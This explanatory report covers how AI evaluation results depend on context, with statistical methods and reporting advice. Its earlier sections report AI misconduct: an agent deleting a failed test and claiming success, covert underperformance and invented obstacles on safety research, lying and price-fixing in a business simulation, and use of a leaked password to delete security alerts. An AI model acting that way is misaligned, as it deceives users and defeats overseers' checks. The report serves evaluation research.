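It is harder to tell how much each cause contributes to the gap between the test and Codex. Hsu and Arnesen matched the real decisions to the test only approximately, as Infobae notes. Some of the gap could come from the test being harder, since a test builder may choose warnings that are tempting to ignore, while many real ones are probably easy to obey. Wrong guesses may account for some of the rest. If all test runs had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points,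 more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest.

OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test may therefore help to compare models even though it doesn't accurately measure how often each one ignores a warning. Comparisons between models with similar scores are less reliable, because the gap between test and real use was much larger for some models than for others. For example, a model that scores 50% in the test with a gap of 10 points would reach 60% in real use, while one that scores 40% with a gap of 37 points would reach 77%. If the differences between the gaps are real and don't come from the matching, then context affects some models' conduct more than others' (a model-by-context interaction).

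### Failures found in ordinary work

Some comparisons begin with real use because nobody had thought to test for the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff used a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. More tests of the old kind might not have helped, since the longer a persistent agent works, the more chances it has to do something unwanted.

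Real sessions can also show how common a problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. These rates can help a firm decide how closely to check an agent's work, but they can't be compared with the much higher rates in tests designed to provoke misconduct, because most ordinary sessions offer little temptation.

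Even records of real use don't fully show how models behave. OpenAI points out that monitors miss some misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Its staff mostly do research, so their sessions may not resemble those at a bank or a hospital.

### A weakness that looked like lack of skill

Real use can suggest a context effect that a controlled test then confirms. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did oddly poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preparations, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the researchers then built coding tasks that differed only in whether the work was described as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra met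 about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions.

The sessions that raised the suspicion could not show whether it was right, because safety research might be harder or the people doing it might have given vaguer instructions. The matched tasks rule out both explanations and still show a context effect of about six points.

The effect appears in a capability score, but the cause is probably propensity, because Astra did better on the same kind of work when it was described differently. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, to about nine points. Williams sees no evidence of a strategy and thinks the model may have treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided openly refusing them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the effect, so comparing the two models only on safety research would have made Astra look less capable than it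 was.

### Work that passes and work that people can use

When capability is being measured, a test may differ from real use more in how the result is judged than in the setting. Automatic tests usually check a list of requirements, while users judge whether the result works, and one missing function can make an application useless to them.

menow.fr's *Créer une application avec l’IA* reports on Co-Design Bench, which gave ten models 273 requests to modify applications. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met about 70% of the requirements on average but met every requirement in only 26.4% of the tasks. A button might appear on the screen and do nothing, or a price might change in a table but not in the total.

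The two percentages describe the same work and differ only in how success is counted, so context explains none of the gap. A model with an independent 70% chance of meeting each of a task's four requirements would meet all four only 24% of the time. A developer and a customer could therefore cite different figures for the same model and both be right.

Neither figure measures usefulness exactly. An application that misses one minor requirement may still be useful, and a programmer might reject one that meets every written requirement because it is badly built. When the parts of an application depend on one another, counting only applications that meet every requirement comes closer to measuring what a customer needs.

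The 26.4% probably understates Astra's success rate in ordinary use, even though the requests came from real sessions. The benchmark over-represents hard requests, including ones that had led users to rephrase or undo the work. Each request was also fixed at the start, whereas a real user who saw the broken total could ask the agent to repair it.

### Success that depends on the simulation

A simulated business makes scoring easier because the tester can count the money. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a year. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on this test, partly by lying, fixing prices and exploiting its partners. It promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to pay it, reasoning that every dollar counted.

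The profit reflects both the model's capability and its propensity for dishonesty. An honest model with the same commercial skill would have earned less wherever dishonesty was profitable, and how profitable it was depends on the simulation. Real customers can complain, real suppliers can stop delivering, and price-fixing is often illegal. If the simulated customers and suppliers were more forgiving, the same conduct would earn more in the test than in a real shop.

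A comparison with a real shop would have to separate the effect of context from the effect of work that the simulation leaves out, such as dealing with theft or a broken machine. A model that lost money because a machine broke down would have faced a different task, and its loss would be little evidence of how it handles customers. To isolate the effect of context, a tester could give the model records of real customers' messages, keep the stock and costs the same, and check whether its prices and refunds changed.

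Mistakes in a simulated environment can also create ways to succeed. In one of OpenAI's security tests, GPT-5.3-Codex detected that its attack had set off an alert. It found a password that the testers had accidentally left in the system's logs, used it to delete the alerts and finished the attack. Finding and using the password took skill, and real companies leave passwords in logs too. But the result is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed in a network without that mistake.

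### Adding a person

Many models work with a person, but both main designs above keep that person's behavior fixed. Deployment Simulation replaces one reply and does not show how the user would have answered the new one. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but they were forecasting misconduct in single replies. Whether someone gets useful help may depend much more on later turns.

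In a written test of medical advice, the model gets the important symptoms in one paragraph, while a real patient may leave one out, or misunderstand or ignore the model's answer. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model identifies the illness in 90% of written cases, but only 50% of people who consult it identify their illness. A tester could give the model the messages those people sent and ask for a direct diagnosis. If it were right 65% of the time, missing or unclear information would account for 25 points of the 40-point gap. Those 25 points are a context effect, because the model received a poorer description of the same illness. The other 15 points would come from how people interpreted and used the model's answers.

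People's results without the model would also matter. If they identified their illness 45% of the time using an ordinary web search, the model would have added only five percentage points, whatever it scored on its own.

One concern is that a model could help a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. A written test can show whether the model knows the procedure, but the novice still has to notice that a sample looks wrong, describe it and carry out the remedy by hand. A trial can measure how much the model helps by randomly giving some novices a model and others only the internet. If the two groups do equally well, the model may lack the knowledge, or the novices may not know what to ask. Having an expert question the model about the novices' failed samples would help distinguish these explanations.

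## How to separate the effect of context from a difference in capability

Randomly giving some novices a model isolates what the model adds, because the two groups are otherwise alike. Separating context from capability requires similar control over both the model and its environment. Claude Opus 5 met 79.5% of the criteria with PharmaCo's full files, and Grok 4.6 met 78.1% with the experts' sets. If one laboratory had run only the first test and another only the second, the two agents would have looked almost equal, although Opus was well ahead whenever both had the same kind of environment.

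### Crossing models with contexts

A crossed design avoids this mistake by having every model attempt every task in every context. Each combination needs several attempts, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time even when nothing has changed. Hua and Lian ran each combination four times and alternated between the two environments over the same five days, so a change in a provider's service should have affected both environments about equally.

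Testers also have to put equal effort into elicitation for every model and context. If a tester spends a week improving the prompts for the sparse environment and no time on the rich one, part of the difference in scores comes from that extra work. The prompts themselves can differ. A tester can follow UK AISI's routine of starting from a baseline and fixing gross failures, as long as every model gets the same number of attempted fixes in every context.

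*WorkWorlds* meets this standard when it compares one agent across environments, but less fully when it compares different agents. Opus ran in Claude Code, Grok in Cursor's command-line tool and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Opus and Sol used medium reasoning effort, and Grok used a high preset. A difference in results between two of these agents could therefore come from the model, the harness or the effort setting.

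An equation can then separate the influences on a score:

logit P(pass) = model + context + model-by-context interaction + task

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance of passing means odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39. Working in logits keeps the predicted pass rates between 0% and 100%, whereas adding percentage points could push them outside that range.

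The model term is a model's average performance across the contexts, and the context term is the shift that a context causes equally in every model's performance. The interaction term is any further shift for one model in one context. The task term is the task's difficulty, which affects all the models equally because they all attempt the same tasks.

The equation can't separate capability from propensity, because an agent that can't search and one that habitually stops searching too soon both get low scores.

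The equation also assumes that a context shifts every task by the same amount, but in PharmaCo, the experts' sets raised the pass rate by 27.1 points on the supplier-change audit and lowered it by 13.0 points on validation defense. A fuller equation adds a task-by-context term and, if there are enough runs, a model-by-task term.

### The agents' scores in PharmaCo

Hua and Lian graded each agent on 72 criteria in each of four runs, for a total of 288 grades per agent in each environment. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

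| Agent | Full files | Experts' sets | Gain (points) | Difference from average gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 6.2 | −2.4 | 1.55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 12.8 | +4.2 | 1.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 6.9 | −1.7 | 1.35 |

Opus met 18 more criteria with the experts' sets than with the full files, Grok met 37 more, and Sol met 20 more. Together, that is 75 more out of 864, an average context effect of 8.7 percentage points. The interaction is how far each agent's gain deviates from this average, in percentage points.

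Opus led Grok by 14.2 points with the full files and by 7.7 with the experts' sets. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Opus's lead with the full files came from being better at finding evidence, an advantage that the experts' sets removed. But Opus's lead over Sol hardly changed (19.8 points and 19.1), while Grok's lead over Sol rose from 5.6 points to 11.4. Grok was the unusual agent, gaining about twice as much from the experts' sets as either of the others.

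Search doesn't explain this pattern well. With the full files, agents met 84% of the criteria whose evidence they had read and 23% of the rest, so each one-point rise in the share of criteria whose evidence they read should add about 0.61 points to the pass rate. That share rose by 12.8 points for Opus, 17.5 for Grok and 22.3 for Sol, which predicts score gains of about 7.8, 10.7 and 13.6 points. Sol gained only half the predicted amount, and the gap between Opus and Grok narrowed by more than twice the predicted 2.9 points. The prediction is rough because it applies the same pass rates to all three agents, but the mismatch suggests that something besides search produced the interaction.

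The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Opus gained the fewest percentage points, but it had only 20.5 left to gain. On the odds scale, its improvement was close to average and Sol's was the smallest. A buyer who wants to know how many more criteria an agent will meet should use percentage points. A researcher comparing underlying skill has more reason to use odds, because they account for a strong agent having less room to improve. A change in the order of two models would appear on both scales.

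Chance could explain the whole interaction. If the grades were independent, the 6.6-point difference between Grok's gain and Opus's would have a standard error of 4.9 points, giving a 95% interval of about −3 to 16. A different agent came first in three of the eight tasks, but those comparisons rest on only 20 to 56 grades per agent in each environment. The PharmaCo scores are stronger evidence that clutter lowers scores in general than that it affects some agents more than others.

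An interaction can also be large when the average effect is small. Wang and colleagues trained agents to use phone apps, then continued the training in either pruned or full apps. The pruned apps gave an 11.8-point advantage when longer attempts had more influence on the training, but a 6.5-point disadvantage when every attempt counted equally. The average effect is an advantage of under 3 points, while the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 18.3 points.

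### How much 864 grades are worth

The grades in PharmaCo are not independent. Several criteria can depend on the same document, so an agent that misses it will fail them all. If a task is unusually hard, every grade from that task will tend to be low. The design effect is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

Here *n* is the number of grades per task and ρ is the correlation between two grades from the same task. Each environment produced 864 grades from eight tasks, or 108 per task on average. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 107 × 0.05, or 6.35, so the 864 grades contain as much information as 136 independent ones. The standard error of a 68% pass rate then rises from 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points.

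Repeating the same tasks more times would barely help. Four times as many runs per task would give 3,456 grades, but the design effect would rise to 22.55, so they would be equivalent to about 153 independent grades. Four times as many tasks, with the original number of runs each, would be equivalent to about 544.

Comparing two environments is easier than estimating either score, because task difficulty shared by both cancels out. The remaining variation is in how much each task benefits from the richer environment. If every grade were independent, the 8.7-point difference would have an interval of about 4.5 to 12.9 points. Hua and Lian resampled whole tasks instead and got an interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points, a design effect of about 3.

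They warn that a nominal 95% interval from eight tasks may not have 95% coverage, and a simpler calculation supports the warning. The eight differences between environments, one per task, average 8.4 points with a standard deviation of 11.6, so the standard error is 11.6/√8, or 4.1. With only eight values, the multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from −1.3 to 18.1. Whether the difference in scores is statistically significant therefore depends on the method. The difference in evidence access is more secure, since the same calculation gives 17.2 points with an interval of 8.5 to 25.9.

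Statisticians have two common ways to handle clustered results. Generalised estimating equations (GEE), which Hua and Lian used, estimate the average difference across tasks and adjust the standard errors for correlation within each task. A hierarchical (or mixed-effects) model gives every task its own difficulty and assumes these difficulties come from a common distribution. It can also give every task its own context effect in the same way, which makes it possible to estimate how much the effect varies and what to expect on a new task.

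Hierarchical models are also useful when some tasks have few grades. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes how they steady the estimates for such tasks by drawing on data from the others. In PharmaCo, shelf-life assessment has only five criteria, while authority response has 14. But a hierarchical model has to estimate how much tasks vary, and Hua and Lian preferred GEE because eight tasks are too few for that. A Bayesian version would produce an answer, but one that depended heavily on its prior assumptions. GEE's standard errors are also unreliable with so few tasks, so neither method makes up for having only eight.

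The case for hierarchical models is stronger with more data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore clustering gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. Resampling whole clusters gave estimates that shifted a lot with the data available. On an agent benchmark, a hierarchical Bayesian model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to changes in the data. A stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since strong prior assumptions also make estimates stable. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI developed a public software package for fitting these models, described in *HiBayES*.

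The right interval also depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A firm that will only ever need PharmaCo's eight tasks can ignore the variation between tasks and use a narrower interval, but anyone drawing conclusions about office work in general has to account for that variation.

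Testers should calculate an interval for the difference between two scores, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends, because paired results share much of their noise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests a stricter rule, which is to declare a difference only when the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. A tester following that rule could miss real context effects. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 2 points, their 95% intervals separate only when the scores are about 7.8 points apart, whereas the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at about 5.5 points. The software described in the first paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for PharmaCo's eight tasks if each task counted as one item.

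### More tasks or more contexts

A tester with money for more runs can add tasks or add contexts. Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, gives a way to choose. It divides the variation in scores among its sources and estimates how reliably a test would rank models if the tester drew new tasks and new conditions. With work environments as the conditions, the formula is:

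reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*T* + *V*(model × context)/*C* + *V*(rest)/(*TC*)]

*V* is the variance from each source, *T* is the number of tasks and *C* is the number of contexts. The formula omits the context's shared effect because it changes every model's score equally and so can't change their order. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms in the denominator but not the model-by-context term. If the model-by-context variance is as large as the model variance, a test with two contexts can't exceed a reliability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. With four contexts, the limit is 0.80.

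Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this method to nearly 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks, treating harnesses as the contexts. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness were very reliable, with values from 0.935 to 0.994 across the benchmarks, but rankings of the underlying models were much less reliable, with values from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would have raised it from 0.148 to 0.153.

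Those estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many combinations were missing. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two harnesses was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. There was more data across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

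The number of models also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the method to conduct, using five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.251. The interval around that estimate ran from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to good.

Testers can also apply this approach to measurements of propensity. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) calculates, as a ratio, how much of the variation in models' preferences among outcomes depends on the instrument used to measure them. A ratio near one means that the measurement describes a particular pairing of model and instrument rather than the model itself. Testers can vary the wording too. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to estimate how much one system's performance changes between prompt templates when the tester can do only a few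 runs.

### Follow-up tests, in order

A crossed design can show that a context changed the scores, but finding out why takes further tests. The table starts with the easy checks that could make later ones pointless.

| Test | What a result would indicate | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the task is solvable in each context | If it is solvable in only one, missing information explains the gap | Reviewers may fill a gap from their own knowledge |
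| Log evidence access | If access and scores fall together, search is the likely cause | Hard-to-find evidence may also be hard to use |
| Hand over the evidence and leave the clutter | If the gap closes, search caused it. If it remains, suspect distraction | The choice of documents is itself a clue |
| Remove distractors in stages | If scores rise among agents that already had the evidence, the clutter was distracting them | Removal may delete useful background or relieve a full memory |
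| Change the harness | If the gap changes, tools or memory management contributed | The new harness may suit one model better |
| Change the test cues | If scores change with the same files, the apparent purpose matters | New cues may also change the instructions |
| Fine-tune on other tasks | If the gap closes, better elicitation can remove it | Training may have taught a new skill |
| Run people in both contexts | If people lose as much, the rich version is harder for anyone | People differ in experience and get tired |

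Two reviewers checked solvability in PharmaCo by judging whether the employee's files held enough evidence for each criterion. They agreed on 66 of the 72 criteria (91.7%), but they would have agreed on about 89% by chance, because one approved 67 and the other 69. Further review of the criteria that either reviewer rejected revealed one real gap in the company's files. A stronger check is to have someone complete the task using only the supplied files and see whether the result passes. The tester has to do this in both the sparse and the rich environment.

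Access logs always have gaps, but a tester can calculate how much they matter by assuming the extremes. If the agents in PharmaCo had read the evidence in all of the unclear full-file cases and in none of the unclear cases with the experts' sets, the drop in access would still be 15.2 points. The opposite assumption gives 19.6 points, so missing records can't explain the drop.

A tester can turn this observation into an experiment by giving the evidence to randomly chosen runs. Providing the documents helps the agent in two ways, by supplying their contents and by showing which documents matter. To separate these effects, the tester could give a third group of runs the same documents mixed with an equal number of irrelevant ones. If that group does almost as well as the group given only the relevant documents, most of the benefit comes from having the contents.

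The same method can test Hua and Lian's explanation of Opus's lead over Grok. If search caused the difference, showing both agents the evidence while leaving all the files in place should shrink the lead from 14 points to about 8. If the lead stays near 14, the full files hurt Grok in some other way.

It is hard to remove distractors without also changing the task. When Wang and colleagues removed some of the records in their phone apps, they kept everything that any solution might need, including the records for both branches of an instruction that contained an "if", and left the remaining entries in their original order. A tester could do the same with office files and compare scores at several sizes, such as 775, 200, 50 and nine files. A steady decline in scores as files are added would suggest a different cause from a sudden drop at the size where the agent's memory fills up.

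In PharmaCo, each model ran in a different harness, so Grok's large gain might be due to Cursor's tool, which may be worse at searching folders than Claude Code or Codex. Running all three models in one shared harness, and each model in at least two, would separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Measuring the effect of test cues would require a separate crossed design, with realistic and artificial versions of both the large and the small file store.

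Fine-tuning comes late because it changes the model. The experiments with password-locked models showed that even harmless models improve with training, so a gain doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. The tester should train on tasks from a different company, so that the model can't improve just by learning where PharmaCo keeps its files.

Testing people comes last because it is expensive. Hua and Lian paid experts $120 an hour. If each task took a person four hours, having ten people do all eight tasks would cost $38,400, about twice what the whole study cost. Each person would do four tasks in each environment, because anyone who repeated a task would remember it. The results would still be useful. If experienced employees also lost nine points with the full files, the drop would reflect how hard the files are to use rather than a weakness peculiar to AI.

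### Is finding evidence in clutter a capability?

Even if these tests show that a model scores lower in a full file store only because it misses evidence, they don't establish whether the model is less capable than its score with the experts' sets suggested or whether the clutter hid what it can do. Hua and Lian count finding evidence as a capability, and employers expect it too. Most firms, for example, expect an accountant to find the right documents as well as draft reports from them.

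An agent's behavior in a sparse test may also be a poor guide to how it will use a rich store of records. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked ten models by how often they read the records before acting. The ranking in nearly empty folders was almost unrelated to the ranking in workplaces full of records, with a correlation of 0.19. These rankings measure conduct rather than capability, since the models had no assigned task in most of those runs, and the nearly empty folders held only two files to read. But they illustrate the problem, because researchers can't learn which models would find information by testing them where there is none to find.

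On the other hand, success at searching depends heavily on things outside the model. Better file names, an index or a faster search tool could raise evidence access without changing the model. A firm can buy these more easily than it can buy better judgement about whether a drug will last two years on the shelf. Counting missed evidence against the model's ability to assess shelf life would also violate Millière and Rathkopf's rule about unrelated demands, since a person can be good at finding evidence and bad at assessing shelf life, or the reverse.

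The two positions are compatible once the report of a test names the ability in question. Finding evidence and using it are both capabilities, and a single pass rate combines them. In practice, though, a score for searching may not carry over from one company's files to another's. An agent that copes well with a pharmaceutical company's folders may do badly with a law firm's, in which case the score describes the agent's fit with the first company. Testing several models in several companies with several search tools would settle this. If the same models scored highest each time, it would be reasonable to speak of a general ability to search.

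Even then, some searches may fail because the agents tend to stop early. Telling half of the agents to keep looking would help to show how many fail for this reason, and it takes almost no effort to try.

### What to report

A report should begin with the claim its results are meant to support. *WorkWorlds* supports the claim that Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code at medium effort, met 79.5% of the criteria with an employee's full files much better than it supports the general claim that Claude Opus 5 can do pharmaceutical office work, because its result is about one system in one company. Official guidance takes a similar approach. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting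 the results.

When choosing objectives, a tester should state whether the result is about the model alone or the model with its harness, whether it is about capability or propensity, and which environments it covers. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft, recommends that NIST make reliability a separate objective because accuracy alone is not enough. Reliability across contexts would fit that proposal.

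The report should describe who selected the files, how many there were and whether anyone checked that the tasks were solvable. It should also give the harness, the reasoning effort, the time and token limits, the elicitation each model received and any failed runs. Hua and Lian disclose that they reran 13 of their 205 attempts, which had crashed, timed out or run out of memory. If such failures were more common with the full files, rerunning them would hide part of the effect of clutter.

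The analysis should report scores separately for every model in every context, along with the number of tasks and grades. It should give the context effect and the interaction with intervals that account for clustering. A separate figure for evidence access lets readers find the number that fits their view of search. NIST's *New Report* adds that testers should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In the PharmaCo case, those assumptions would include whether the eight tasks represent a larger population.

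A crossed design can also help companies meet the EU AI Code of Practice's requirement that elicitation match both potential misusers and expected use. One context would give the model every advantage, and another would reproduce ordinary working conditions. A company with scores only from expert-picked files would find it hard to show that its test matched expected use, since ordinary users rarely have an expert to choose their files. The results of changing the test cues would be relevant to the code's separate requirement about deception by the model.

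Guidance on interpreting the results is scarcer. NAAIMES does not cover it, and refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for agents' reliability, harnesses and test environments. That makes it more important for testers to publish results that others can reanalyse. Hua and Lian have released their code and the grade for every criterion in every run, so anyone can fit a different statistical model or calculate a proper interval for the interaction. They have not released PharmaCo itself or the full records of the agents' work, so outsiders can't check which documents the agents read.
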